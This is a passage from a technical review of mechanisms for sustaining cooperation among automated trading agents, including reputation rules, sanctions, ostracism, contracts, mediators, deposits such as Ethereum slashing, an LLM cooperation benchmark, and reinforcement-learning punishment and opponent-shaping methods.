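| 5 | −2 | 2 | 3 | No |
| 5 | −4 | 2 | 5 | Yes |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | No |
| 4 | −1 | 1 | 2 | Yes |

When T is 5 and S is −4, cooperation depends on some agents that cooperate with everyone, even partners that are about to defect. Clark and colleagues call them supercooperators. In their construction, an agent's behavior depends on how many defections are on its record, and an agent that reaches a set limit becomes a permanent outcast. New agents defect because they are too far from the limit for another defection to hurt them much. After a certain number of defections, they begin to cooperate, but only with partners that will also cooperate. An agent one defection short of the limit cooperates with everyone to avoid becoming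 an outcast.

Supercooperators lose 5 points whenever they cooperate with a defector, but they add few defections to their own records, so fewer agents reach the limit. The other cooperators then meet fewer outcasts and have fewer justified defections recorded against them. However, there cannot be too many supercooperators, because if they made up half the population in this example, an agent that always defected would earn as much as one that always met cooperators. Mueller warned that unconditional cooperators attract defectors, but supercooperators are less vulnerable because the agents that exploit them eventually become outcasts.

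Letting agents decline to trade avoids most of these difficulties. If declining leaves both sides with slightly less than 1 point, C can decline to deal with A instead of defecting, and the community can ignore refusals when it judges C's record. Agents have no reason to decline a cooperative partner, because they would give up about 2 points. Clark and colleagues show that own-action records can then support cooperation. This is easy to implement for software agents, since a marketplace only has to record refusals separately from failures to deliver.

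### How many defections to tolerate

Agents may not have complete records of each other's behavior. In *Observations on Cooperation* (Heller and Mohlin, 2017), each agent sees only a small random sample of what its partner did to others. Some agents follow fixed strategies even when they would gain by changing, and Heller and Mohlin show that a small share of such agents is enough to make contagion fail.

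They find essentially one rule that supports full cooperation when agents see at least two past actions. An agent cooperates if it sees no defections, defects if it sees two or more, and defects only with some probability if it sees exactly one. This rule tolerates some accidental defections, but an agent that defects often will usually show at least two defections in a large enough sample. The probability of punishing a single defection has to balance what an agent gains by defecting now against the harm to its reputation. As with Clark and colleagues' own-action records, the rule works only if defecting gains more against a defector than against a cooperator, so it fails with the running payoffs.

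Showing agents both sides of each sampled exchange does not solve the problem here. Heller and Mohlin find that cooperation under this condition requires the gain from defecting to be less than half of what the victim loses. A gains 2 points and B loses 3, so the gain is too large. To deter defection, agents would have to punish most defections they see, and many of the recorded defections on cooperators would then come from ordinary agents punishing a partner for past defections. Defecting on another defector would become a stronger sign that an agent will defect again than defecting on a cooperator, and agents that exploit cooperators would no longer face the threat of punishment. Clark and colleagues' agents avoid this confusion because they see complete records, from which they can predict exactly how a partner will behave.

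Heller and Mohlin's solution is to show observers an agent's move only when its partner cooperated. Justified retaliation then never appears in the sample, and cooperation is possible in every prisoner's dilemma. A marketplace could do this by deleting an agent's move from the public record whenever its partner also defected.

*Generosity and the Emergence of Forgiveness in the Donation Game* (Griffiths and Oren) tests tolerance with graded reputations instead of samples. Its simulations have 100 agents with reputations from −5 to +5. In each generation, a randomly chosen donor decides 300 times whether to give up 0.1 points so that a recipient gains 1 point, with a new donor drawn each time. A donor helps if the recipient's reputation reaches the donor's threshold. Observers raise the donor's reputation by 1 for helping and lower it by 1 for refusing. Up to 20 per cent of donations fail,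 and observers misread up to 20 per cent of what they see. Strategies that earn more points produce more offspring. Each setting has 100 runs of 100,000 generations.

The simulations compare two ways of overlooking defections:

- **Generosity** has a fixed probability of between 1 and 5 per cent, whatever the other agent's score.
- **Forgiveness**, as Griffiths and Oren use the word, depends on the score and on a personal setting that evolves. At the most forgiving setting, the probability is about 55 per cent for an agent with a score of 4, 5 per cent at 0 and 0.25 per cent at −5.

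Either can apply to the donor's decision to help or to the observer's judgement. For example, a donor may help a recipient whose score is too low to qualify for help, or an observer may leave a donor's score unchanged after the donor refuses to help.

Both forms of generosity raised average payoffs, and helping despite a low score worked better than leaving the score unchanged. Earlier work with only good and bad reputations had found that generous judgements reduced cooperation, so the finer scale may explain the difference. Forgiveness in deciding whether to help was moderately effective, but less so than either form of generosity. Forgiveness in judging others brought little benefit when observers saw only 80 per cent of interactions, perhaps because it made the scores less accurate.

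Surprisingly, forgiveness, which considers an agent's past, did worse than generosity, which overlooks defections at random. Griffiths and Oren could not fully explain this, since forgiveness could have evolved to imitate generosity. In their setup, a wasted donation loses the donor only a tenth of what a successful one gives the recipient, which also favours tolerance. B, by contrast, loses 3 points when A exploits it.

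### Graduated sanctions

A community can also tolerate the first few defections by using graduated sanctions, which start mild and become harsher if an agent keeps defecting. Clark and colleagues cite Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how communities manage shared resources. In 1990 she found that giving violators a chance to resume cooperation before they face harsher punishment helps to sustain cooperation, because occasional violations do not cause it to break down too quickly. The supercooperator stage in Clark and colleagues' model works similarly, since an agent near the limit can still avoid becoming an outcast.

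A graduated scale reserves severe punishment for cases with strong evidence, as Radner's long reviews do, but it also responds to each failure immediately. A marketplace could charge an agent a small fine for each missing file and suspend it after four missing files in 20 rounds. The fines have to be large enough to deter a single defection, or agents will defect three times in every 20 rounds and avoid suspension.

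### Who pays for punishment

An agent that punishes by defecting on an agent in bad standing loses nothing, because the other agent is about to defect too. In costly punishment, the punisher lowers its own payoff to reduce another agent's, for example by spending computing time to investigate A and block its requests. Every agent in the market benefits if this deters A, but only the punisher bears the loss. Each agent would therefore rather have another agent punish A, even if all of them want A punished.

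Punished agents may also strike back. Wolff (2012), in *Retaliation and the Role for Punishment in the Evolution of Cooperation*, models groups of three that play repeatedly. In one of his examples, a cooperator pays 1 point to give each of the other two 2 points. After each round, a member can pay half a point to take 1.5 points from another, and anyone punished can do the same in return. Four types compete:

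- Punishing cooperators punish defectors, but stop once a defector strikes back.
- Conditional cooperators never punish, and keep cooperating as long as at least one other member does.
- Reluctant cooperators defect until somebody punishes them.
- Retaliators never cooperate and always strike back.

In a group with two punishers, a defector that retaliates loses 3 points to their punishment and spends 1 point striking back at both. They then leave it alone, and in every later round it keeps the 1 point it would have lost by cooperating. If the game continues with probability δ after each round, cooperating would lose it 1/(1 − δ) points in total, so retaliating leaves it better off when δ exceeds 0.75. A longer relationship usually makes cooperation easier, but here it also gives defectors more time to benefit from having scared off their punishers.

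At δ = 0.6, punishers can keep retaliators out if they make up more than 62.5 per cent of the population. Conditional cooperators gradually reduce this majority. They benefit from punishment without giving up any payoff to carry it out, so they spread whenever a few defectors remain to be punished. Once punishers become too rare, retaliators take over. If agents occasionally switch strategies at random, the population goes through short periods of cooperation separated by longer periods of defection.

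At δ = 0.8, the population settles into a mixture of conditional cooperators and defectors. Without random switching, 50 per cent of agents cooperate in the first round and 37.5 per cent in later rounds. If 1 per cent switch at random, a few punishers survive and these shares rise to 60.4 and 52.9 per cent. Wolff concludes that punishment can start or increase cooperation but cannot maintain full cooperation by itself.

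These results depend on punishers backing down. An AI agent could follow a fixed rule to keep punishing, which would make it pointless to strike back. But Wolff left such punishers out of the competition because they never do better than punishers that stop, so an operator that chose its agent's rule by results would probably not choose persistence. Unreliable punishment is another weakness. *The cost of noise* (Salahshour, Oberhauser and Smerlak, 2021) found in experiments that punishment with an element of chance was not enough to sustain cooperation.

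### Exclusion

Refusing to deal with a defector requires no investigation or attack, and gives the defector less opportunity to strike back. It can also work without every agent joining. Suppose A meets a random agent each round and gets 1 point instead of 3 if that agent refuses to trade. At δ = 0.9, a two-round boycott deters A if at least 59 per cent of agents join. A ten-round boycott needs only 17 per cent, but does more harm to an agent that failed by accident.

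Each agent that excludes A still gives up 2 points if A would have cooperated. *Cooperation in a Repeated Prisoners’ Dilemma with Ostracism* (Hirshleifer and Rasmusen, 1989) examines whether a group will expel a defector when everyone would be better off keeping it. Each round begins with a vote, and one member's vote is enough to expel another for one round. The remaining members then choose whether to cooperate, and each gains more when more of them do.

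Under one proposed rule, members expel anyone who defected in the previous round. They also expel anyone who voted against an innocent member or failed to vote against a guilty one. Expelled members return after one round with no further penalty. A member who spares a defector is penalized individually but shares the benefit of keeping it with the whole group.

This rule can sustain cooperation even when everyone knows which round is the last. All members defect in that round whatever happens, so they lose nothing if the group is smaller and are willing to expel anyone who defected in the round before. This threat keeps members cooperating until the last round. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so backward induction supports cooperation instead of unravelling it.

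The result requires that agents lose more from expulsion than they can gain by defecting, that they care enough about the next round, and that they lose nothing by voting. In the last round, members are indifferent about expelling a defector, so even a small loss from voting would stop them, and threats of expulsion in earlier rounds would no longer be credible. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen suggest that "a little morality", meaning a slight preference for punishing wrongdoers, would solve this. An operator could build such a preference into an agent. Expulsion also has to be hard to escape, so in an open market a new name must be expensive or newcomers must pay dues.

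To apply the rule in a market, agents would need to know who traded with an outcast and whether that partner was already an outcast at the time. Clark and colleagues' richer records do not include the partner's standing, so the marketplace would have to add it.

Exclusion can enforce harmful rules just as well as useful ones. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen give an example with six players and two rounds, in which following a custom earns fewer points than ignoring it. Without ostracism, everyone ignores the custom and gets 200 points each. If the players expel anyone who ignores it in the first round, they all follow it in that round and get 125 each. A player that refused would get 40 points in the first round, then be expelled and lose 150 in the second. The custom could be a fixed wage or a ban on hiring members of a minority. Among trading agents, it could be a rule against dealing with a cheaper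 supplier.

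## Contracts, mediators and deposits

In the schedules described so far, some agent has to retaliate, pay or vote after a defection, when it may prefer not to. A and B can avoid this by agreeing on the response before they start trading and having a program or a third party carry it out.

| Arrangement | What the agents fix beforehand | Who carries it out | After an accidental missing file |
|---|---|---|---|
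| Automatic contract | A transfer for each defection | The payment system | A pays B and trade continues |
| Levelled commitment | A price for withdrawing | The payment system or a court | A pays if a failure counts as a withdrawal |
| Mediator | A public plan for choosing moves | The mediator | Nothing, unless the plan covers failures |
| Readable programs | The code that chooses each agent's move | Each agent's own program | Nothing, if A's code still cooperates |
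| Deposit | A sum to forfeit for each defection | Whoever holds the deposit | A forfeits the sum |

### Automatic transfers

*Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) lets agents sign contracts that move rewards between them according to what they do. One agent proposes a contract, and it takes effect only if all the others accept. The agents can still choose any action, but the environment makes the transfers automatically, so no agent can break the contract.

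Suppose A and B agree that an agent that defects pays its partner 2.5 points. If both defect, the payments cancel.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | A 3, B 3 | A 2.5, B 2.5 |
| **A defects** | A 2.5, B 2.5 | A 1, B 1 |

Cooperating is now better for each agent whatever the other does, and any transfer above 2 points has this effect. The contract works even in a single round, because the payment is immediate and does not depend on future trade. If A's job crashes, A ends the day with 2.5 points instead of 5, B ends it with 2.5 instead of 0, and both cooperate the next day. If the log records 5 per cent of moves incorrectly, the transfer must be at least 2.22 points.

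Christoffersen and colleagues prove that every subgame-perfect equilibrium maximises the agents' total payoff if they can observe everything and write sufficiently detailed contracts. But the agent that proposes the contract takes the whole gain. A could demand almost 2 points from B for signing, and B would still do slightly better than under mutual defection. The guarantee fails if more than one agent can make proposals.

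Researchers tested contracts on groups of two, four and eight agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take. In a game called Cleanup, agents earn rewards by eating apples, which grow only if somebody clears waste from a river. Clearing waste earns nothing, so selfish agents leave it to others. Under a contract, an agent receives a reward from the others for each piece of waste it removes.

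In the prisoner's dilemma, contracts achieved the highest possible total payoff for every group size. Standard training worked less well in the larger Cleanup groups. Agents did better if they first practised under randomly chosen contracts and only then learned which ones to propose and accept. However, the researchers designed the contracts by hand, and the agents chose only the size of the payment.

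### A price for withdrawing

In the 1990s, Tuomas Sandholm and Victor Lesser proposed levelled commitment contracts for automated negotiation. These contracts let either side withdraw by paying a price stated in advance. Christoffersen and colleagues list them among earlier ways for agents to commit themselves.

If B loses 3 points when A withdraws, A should have to give B 3 points to withdraw. A will then withdraw only if another offer is worth more than 3 points to it, and B loses nothing.

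However, A may hold out, hoping that B withdraws first and pays instead. Suppose both announce their decisions at the same time, the payments cancel if both withdraw, and B has a one in four chance of withdrawing. A then does best to wait unless its other offer is worth more than 4 points, so it passes up some offers that would have left the pair better off.

The contract also has to cover unintended failures. If A pays 3 points for withdrawing with a day's notice and 4 for failing to deliver without notice, it has a reason to warn B as soon as it expects trouble. A would also pay 4 points after a crash without warning, whether or not it was at fault.

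### Mediators

A mediator chooses moves for any agent that delegates to it, following a plan that everyone can read beforehand. In the prisoner's dilemma, the plan can be to cooperate for both agents if both delegate, and to defect for the delegating agent if only one does.

If B delegates, A gets 3 points by delegating too and at most 1 by choosing for itself. If B does not delegate, the mediator defects for A, which is A's best move anyway. So delegating is never worse for A, even in a single round without payments.

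One weakness is that delegations may not arrive. If 5 per cent are lost and the agents who sent them defect, both agents get 1 point in almost a tenth of rounds, and their average falls to about 2.8. The mediator also controls only whether A tries to deliver the file. A's job can still crash and leave B without it, so the plan needs a separate rule for such failures.

*Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021) calls this design a Punishing Mediator. Unless every agent delegates, the mediator uses those that did to punish those that did not. This causes more trouble in larger groups, where even rare failures to delegate would lead to punishment in most rounds. The paper's alternative, the Pareto Mediator, does not punish and only tries to improve the payoffs of the agents that delegate.

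*Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trains the mediator alongside the agents to maximise the total reward of those that delegate to it. Agents decide again whether to delegate after a fixed number of steps, which limits how long a poor mediator can control them.

### Programs that read each other's code

*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes that a one-sided promise cannot solve the prisoner's dilemma. If agent A binds itself to cooperate, agent B still does best by defecting. A's commitment has to depend on B's, which is possible if each agent submits a program that can read the other's code before moving.

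The simplest such program, CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Two CliqueBots are in a program equilibrium, since an agent that submits anything else gets at most 1 point. But *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that even adding a comment to one program's code makes the two defect on each other.

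A sturdier program, the ε-grounded Fair Bot, cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise it runs its partner's program and copies the result. When two of them meet, each simulation may start another, but the chain eventually reaches a program that cooperates outright, and all the others copy it. With ε at 0.05, this takes 20 steps on average.

A partner that always defects gets cooperation only 5 per cent of the time and averages 1.2 points. Unlike a tit-for-tat agent, B can usually foresee the defection and respond in the same round. A therefore has little reason to submit a defecting program, and B rarely has to carry out the threat.

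Other Fair Bots cooperate if they can prove that their partner will. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that these programs cooperate with ε-grounded Fair Bots, so A and B do not have to use the same design.

Errors can spread through a chain of simulations. If each program misreads the result of its simulation 1 per cent of the time, two Fair Bots with ε at 0.05 cooperate only 86 per cent of the time. Raising ε to 0.3 shortens the chain and raises cooperation to 98 per cent, but it also lets a program that always defects average about 2.2 points. A crash after the programs have chosen their moves does less damage, because B can see that A's code still cooperates.

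Groups are harder to handle than pairs. According to *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), if each program in a group of three simulates the other two, every simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average. If ε is less than one half, the number of simulations can grow without limit.

*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) shows that some programs that seem bound to defect on each other in fact cooperate, and vice versa, so a designer who reads the code may still fail to predict the outcome. Mutual defection also remains possible, because two programs that always play a one-shot equilibrium are themselves in equilibrium, as *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) observes. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language models wrote programs that analyse the partner's code and adapt to it.

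### How large a deposit has to be

A can also place a deposit with a third party, which takes part of it whenever the log records a defection. The smallest deduction that deters A equals the smallest effective fine, (T − R)/(δ(h − f)), where h is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. The table uses the payoffs from the running example, with δ = 0.9.

| Defections detected | False alarms | Smallest forfeit that deters | Honest agent's loss per round |
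|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 2.36 | 0.02 |
| 95% | 5% | 2.47 | 0.12 |
| 50% | 1% | 4.54 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 5% | 4.94 | 0.25 |
| 20% | 1% | 11.70 | 0.12 |
| 20% | 5% | 14.81 | 0.74 |

The honest agent's loss depends only on the ratio of the detection rate to the false-alarm rate. A log that detects 20 per cent of defections with 1 per cent false alarms is about as good for an honest agent as one that detects 95 per cent with 5 per cent false alarms, but the first log requires a forfeit almost five times as large. If forfeits go to an outsider and the detection rate is less than twice the false-alarm rate, honest agents lose more in forfeits than they gain from trading.

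The advantage of a deposit over a fine is that A has already paid it. B could use the threat of one round of penance to collect at most 3 points, whereas a deposit holder can take 14.81 even if A stops trading or disappears. Changing names does not help A either, because each new name needs its own deposit.

Slow decisions require larger deposits. If the holder needs five days to settle a claim, A can defect five times before it loses anything. Each forfeit also has to rise from 2.47 to 3.76 points because A discounts later losses, so a deposit that covers all five has to be at least 18.8 points. If δ reflects impatience, A loses about 1.9 points a round by having that much tied up, which is nearly all of the 2 points it gains from cooperation.

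### Ethereum's automatic penalties

The public blockchain Ethereum has run a deposit system of this kind for years. Its validators are programs that vote on which blocks of transactions to accept. An operator has to lock up at least 32 ether for each one. A validator that signs two contradictory messages loses part of this deposit and its place in the system, a penalty called slashing. The two signatures prove the offence, so nobody has to judge whether it happened.

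They do not prove intent, however. Slashing is meant to deter attacks, but it has mostly punished accidents. According to eth2book's *Slashing*, a chapter of an online handbook, almost every slashing so far happened because an operator ran the same validator keys on two machines, perhaps to guard against breakdowns. The handbook mentions one attack as an exception.

SSV Network's *Post-Mortem* (2025) describes one such accident. On 10 September 2025, Ethereum slashed 40 validators that used SSV's software. The staking company Ankr confirmed that 39 of them were its own and that it had started a second copy of them by mistake during maintenance. SSV had not yet established why the other one was slashed.

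Rated's *Slashing on Ethereum* reports that the initial penalty was 0.25 ETH when the system started, rose to 0.5 ETH and then 1 ETH, and is now about 0.0078 ETH for a validator with 32 ETH. Ethereum's *Electra -- The Beacon Chain*, the specification for the upgrade that made the last change, sets the penalty at 1/4096 of the validator's stake. The same upgrade allowed validators to hold up to 2,048 ETH. At the old rate of 1/32, a validator of that size could have lost 64 ETH for a single mistake.

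A second penalty is larger when more validators are slashed around the same time. It takes a share of the validator's stake equal to three times the share of all stake that was slashed in the 18 days before and after.

| Share of all stake slashed in that period | Second penalty for a validator with 32 ETH |
|---|---|
| One validator in about a million | 0.00009 ETH |
| 1% | 0.96 ETH |
| 10% | 9.6 ETH |
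| One third or more | 32 ETH |

The first figure is from *Ethereum’s Pectra Upgrade*, a guide by the staking company Chorus One. If each of the 40 validators in the September incident held 32 ETH, the second penalty would have been only about 0.004 ETH each. The penalty grows with the harm an attack could do, because a lone validator that contradicts itself can do little, but a large group might be trying to make the network accept conflicting records.

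Ethereum's penalty also grows when many honest operators share a fault, because their failures look the same as an attack. Rated, which tracks validators, had counted 573 slashings by June 2026, and two operators, Kraken and Bitcoin Suisse, accounted for 207 of them. AI agents built on the same model could also fail together. A penalty like Ethereum's would give their operators a reason to use different models, but it could ruin honest operators if a widely used model had a fault.

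Ethereum destroys the ether it takes from a slashed validator, so nobody profits from a false accusation except through a small reward for reporting. For about 36 days, the slashed validator also incurs penalties for missed votes. For a network of 500,000 validators, eth2book estimates that these penalties total up to 0.083 ETH, roughly ten times the current initial penalty.

Validators that merely go offline lose much less. In *[Post-Mortem] Execution Layer Data Corruption Incident*, an operator working for Lido, a service that stakes ether for its customers, reports that a corrupted database stopped some of its validators from voting in April 2026. Ethereum did not slash them, and the operator reimbursed 0.9778 ETH in missed rewards. Solstice (2026), another operator, promised 1.0772 ETH after a failed software update disrupted between 100 and 500 validators for over six hours. Both operators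 covered the compensation themselves, outside Ethereum's automatic rules.

dapplion, Wahrstätter and colleagues (2024), in *EIP-7716*, propose that penalties for being offline should also rise when unusually many validators fail at once.

### CoopEval: four mechanisms compared

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested how well language models cooperate under four families of mechanisms:

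- **Repetition:** the same players meet again, with a continuation probability of 0.8.
- **Reputation:** players change partners each round and see their new partner's recent history. In a fuller version, they also see the histories of that partner's earlier partners.
- **Mediation:** players can delegate their move to a mediator.
- **Contracts:** players can agree on payments that depend on their actions.

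For mediation and contracts, each model proposed a design, the players voted, and they played under the winning proposal. They could still refuse to delegate to the mediator or sign the contract.

The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They played four games in every combination, with instructions to maximise their own points:

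- In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation paid 2 points and mutual defection 1.
- In the traveler's dilemma, each player names a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers differ, the lower player gets the lower number plus 2, and the higher player gets it minus 2.
- In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money while the other decides whether to share the returns.
- In the public goods game, three players decide whether to pay into a pool, which grows by half and is then divided equally.

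The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved. Zero is the payoff when everyone defects, and 100 per cent is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result after Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which users gradually switched to higher-scoring models. The researchers could not run this simulation for reputation.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Traveler's dilemma | Trust | Public goods | Average | After switching |
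|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 6% | 9% | 3% | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 77% | 36% | 89% | 33% | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation | 41% | 4% | 67% | 17% | 32% | – |
| Reputation, fuller version | 36% | 2% | 43% | 10% | 23% | – |
| Mediation | 83% | 67% | 81% | 47% | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 84% | 71% | 78% | 88% | 80% | 100% |

Without a mechanism, every model except the older GPT-4o almost always defected. Contracts did best on average, with their largest lead in the three-player game. Repetition did best in the trust game. Once users could switch models, it did almost as well overall as mediation and contracts. Mediation did worse at first because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate even when it was in their interest.

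The poor results for reputation are surprising, because Tewolde and colleagues prove that the fuller version, like the other mechanisms, can support cooperation. Clark and colleagues' theory also favours records that show what an agent's partners did. But the models cooperated less when they had this information. They also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history. Longer histories and a higher chance of further rounds also tended to reduce cooperation under reputation.

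The models usually wrote workable contracts. In the public goods game, 94 per cent of proposals made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the others did, as did 81 per cent in the prisoner's dilemma. The trust game was harder. Claude's success rate was 83 per cent, and the other models' rates ranged from 50 to 67 per cent.

The gains were not always evenly shared. Under contracts, Gemini without reasoning averaged 114 per cent of the payoff from full cooperation, while Claude, which Tewolde and colleagues describe as sometimes too nice, averaged 56 per cent.

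CoopEval assumes that mediators and contracts always work as written, and it does not add execution or perception errors. It therefore measures whether models can agree on a response in advance, but not how that response performs after an accident. Each combination of models, game and mechanism ran only three times, so the averages are more reliable than any single matchup. The newest models tested date from 2025, and agents trained or equipped for such games might behave differently.

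### Trusting the enforcer and the wording

One objection to all these devices is that even if A no longer has to trust B, both have to trust whoever holds the money or runs the mediator. A badly worded contract may also fail to cover the defection that matters.

An enforcer that holds a deposit of 2.47 points from each of 1,000 agents may be tempted to steal all 2,470. If stealing would lose it all future business, it would need to earn about 0.27 points per agent in fees each round to make honesty worthwhile at δ = 0.9, but only about 0.025 at δ = 0.99. Using an enforcer moves the risk of cheating from the traders to the enforcer, but one enforcer may be easier to watch than 1,000 traders. Ethereum further reduces the need for trust by having many validators apply the same public rules, with their own deposits at stake.

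Flaws in a contract's wording are harder to fix. If the contract defines delivery as a file that arrives by noon, A can send an empty file and keep its deposit. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) describes two ways to record an agreement that language models have negotiated. One turns it into a formal contract that a program can apply. The other keeps the whole conversation, and a judge model reads it at every turn to decide whether the agreement covers a proposed move. The judge could rule that an empty file breaks the agreement, but it could also penalise an honest agent by mistake. In the deposit example with 95 per cent detection, raising the false-alarm rate from 1 to 5 per cent increases an honest agent's loss from 0.02 to 0.12 points a round.

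Even an incomplete contract can make ordinary retaliation easier. Suppose a contract prevents A from withholding files but not from sending poor data, and sending poor data saves A only 0.5 points. At δ = 0.9, one round of mutual defection is too short to deter A from withholding a file, but it is more than enough to deter A from sending poor data.

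## Punishment learned by reinforcement learning agents

In all the arrangements described so far, somebody wrote the rule that A and B follow. Their operators could instead train them by reinforcement learning and let them discover by trial and error when retaliation benefits them. Without help, most agents trained this way learn to defect and keep defecting.

### Why independent learners defect

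A reinforcement learning agent learns a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each situation. Suppose agents A and B each start with a 50% chance of cooperating and remember only the other's last move. Whatever B did last, A averages 1.5 points in the next round by cooperating and 3 by defecting, so A learns to cooperate less, whether B has just cooperated or defected.

B would gain from cooperating only if A's next move depended strongly enough on B's last one. At δ = 0.9, A would have to be about 48 percentage points more likely to cooperate after B cooperated than after B defected. But A starts out equally likely to cooperate in both cases, and at first its learning lowers both probabilities equally. B therefore learns to defect too. Once both mostly defect, an agent that tries cooperating usually gets 0 points instead of 1.

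Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) found in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* that agents with random starting policies end up defecting with high probability when they learn independently. One well-known reason is that each agent treats the other as a fixed part of its environment.

The same assumption makes it hard for agents to learn to punish. Suppose agent A can give up 1 point to take 3 points from agent B. A loses its point immediately and benefits only if B later defects less, which may take thousands of rounds. Because A's learning method assumes that B's policy will not change, it does not credit the punishment with any change in that policy. A therefore tends to stop punishing before B has learned to avoid punishment.

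*Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) added a punishing action to several existing learning methods. In a coin-collecting game, independent learners never learned to punish effectively and kept taking each other's coins.

### Approximate Markov tit for tat

In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) built retaliation into the agent instead of waiting for it to emerge. Their method, approximate Markov tit for tat (amTFT), is for games in which cooperating or defecting takes a long sequence of moves.

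1. Before the game, the agent learns two policies by playing against itself. The cooperative policy maximises the sum of both players' rewards, and the selfish one maximises each player's own.
2. During the game, the agent starts with the cooperative policy. When its partner departs from that policy, the agent simulates how the game would continue after the actual move and after the cooperative one. The difference in the partner's total reward is the partner's debit.
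3. The agent adds up the debits. When the sum passes a threshold, it simulates how long it would have to defect for the partner to lose more than the debit multiplied by a safety factor, α.
4. It follows the selfish policy for that long, then clears the debit and returns to cooperation.

In the running example, A gains 2 points by defecting. With α at 1.2, B would look for a retaliation that takes more than 2.4 points from A, discounted to the round in which it starts. One round of defection takes 2 points and two rounds take 3.8, so B would defect for two rounds, which is the shortest retaliation that deters defection at δ = 0.9. A would not have to do penance, because B returns to cooperation whatever A does during the retaliation.

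Lerer and Peysakhovich tested the method in the coin game, where two players move around a small board collecting coins. A player earns 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. The table compares amTFT with three other strategies. The third column compares each strategy's score against a defector with the score a defector would have earned in its place.

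| Strategy | Score against itself | Against a defector, relative to defecting | Partner's gain from cooperating instead of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 68 | −58 | −41 |
| Always defect | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| Grim trigger | 2 | 0 | −59 |
| amTFT | 63 | −16 | 33 |

Only amTFT made cooperation the better choice for its partner. Grim trigger did no better than constant defection because it treated any departure from its own cooperative policy as a defection, including a harmless detour to the same coin. With amTFT, such a detour creates no debit on average. The results were similar in a version of the video game Pong where a player who scores gains 1 point and the other player loses 2.

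Lerer and Peysakhovich also paired a new learning agent with a fixed partner in the coin game. The agent learned to take every coin when its partner always cooperated or always defected. When its partner used amTFT, it learned to cooperate, and both agents scored higher in the long run.

An agent using amTFT has to know the game well enough to simulate it, including its partner's payoffs. The agent also returns to cooperation after every punishment, so a constant defector can exploit it repeatedly in a long game. Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest raising α with each punishment. Small estimation errors could also add up over a long game until they pass the fixed threshold, causing the agent to punish a partner that has not defected. Radner's review strategies avoid this by allowing a larger margin in longer reviews.

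### Shaping how a partner learns

Opponent shaping corrects the assumption that the partner's policy is fixed. An ordinary learner adjusts its own policy settings, a, to raise its expected payoff V_A(a, b), where b stands for the partner's settings. Foerster and colleagues' method, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), instead raises

V_A(a, b + Δb), with Δb = η ∂V_B/∂b.

Here Δb is the next learning step that A expects B to take, and η is B's learning rate. This adds the following term to A's own learning step:

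η × (∂V_A/∂b) × (∂²V_B/∂a∂b).

The first of the two derivatives measures how much A gains when B changes its policy, and the second measures how much A's settings affect B's incentive to change. For the coin-tossing agents at δ = 0.9, B initially loses 1.5 points by cooperating in a round. This loss shrinks by about 0.27 points if A becomes 10 percentage points more likely to cooperate after B cooperates, and by about 0.37 points if A becomes 10 percentage points less likely to cooperate after B defects. Since A benefits when B cooperates, the extra term pushes A towards both changes, and so towards tit for tat.

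In Foerster and colleagues' repeated prisoner's dilemma, two LOLA agents learned to play tit for tat, although *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) notes that they followed it with high probability rather than always. A LOLA agent also earned more than an ordinary learner when the two played each other, and LOLA had the highest average score in a tournament of learning methods.

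LOLA's main flaw is that it assumes its partner is an ordinary learner. *COLA* (2022) describes LOLA agents as "arrogant" because they expect to shape their partners without adapting to being shaped themselves. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) points out that LOLA also looks only one learning step ahead. A later method, M-FOS, looks further by treating each whole game as a single move in a longer game.

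Another successor, Advantage Alignment, comes close to an explicit schedule. An action's advantage is how much better it is than the agent's usual play in that situation. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives the formula, which for two agents amounts to

adjusted advantage = own advantage now + βδ × (own past advantages) × (partner's advantage now).

The number β sets the strength of the effect. If A has been doing worse than usual, the sum of its past advantages is negative, so actions that harm B receive extra credit. Actions that help B receive extra credit if A has been doing better than usual. The response is temporary because recent rounds count more than older ones.

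The formula does not account for who caused A's losses, which could come from A's own bad moves. The method works with more than two agents, but the same sum applies to all of A's partners, so a defection by one also encourages actions that harm the others.

Many of these methods also require information that B would not normally have about A. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares what information the methods need. The paper's own method, DUOS, learns the learning rule itself.

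| Method | What the agent needs while it learns |
|---|---|
| LOLA | The partner's policy settings, or a model of them, and its payoffs and learning rule |
| Advantage Alignment | Estimates of how much the partner gains from each action |
| M-FOS | Both policies in simple games, or both players' rewards in the coin game |
| DUOS | Its own experience and payoffs |

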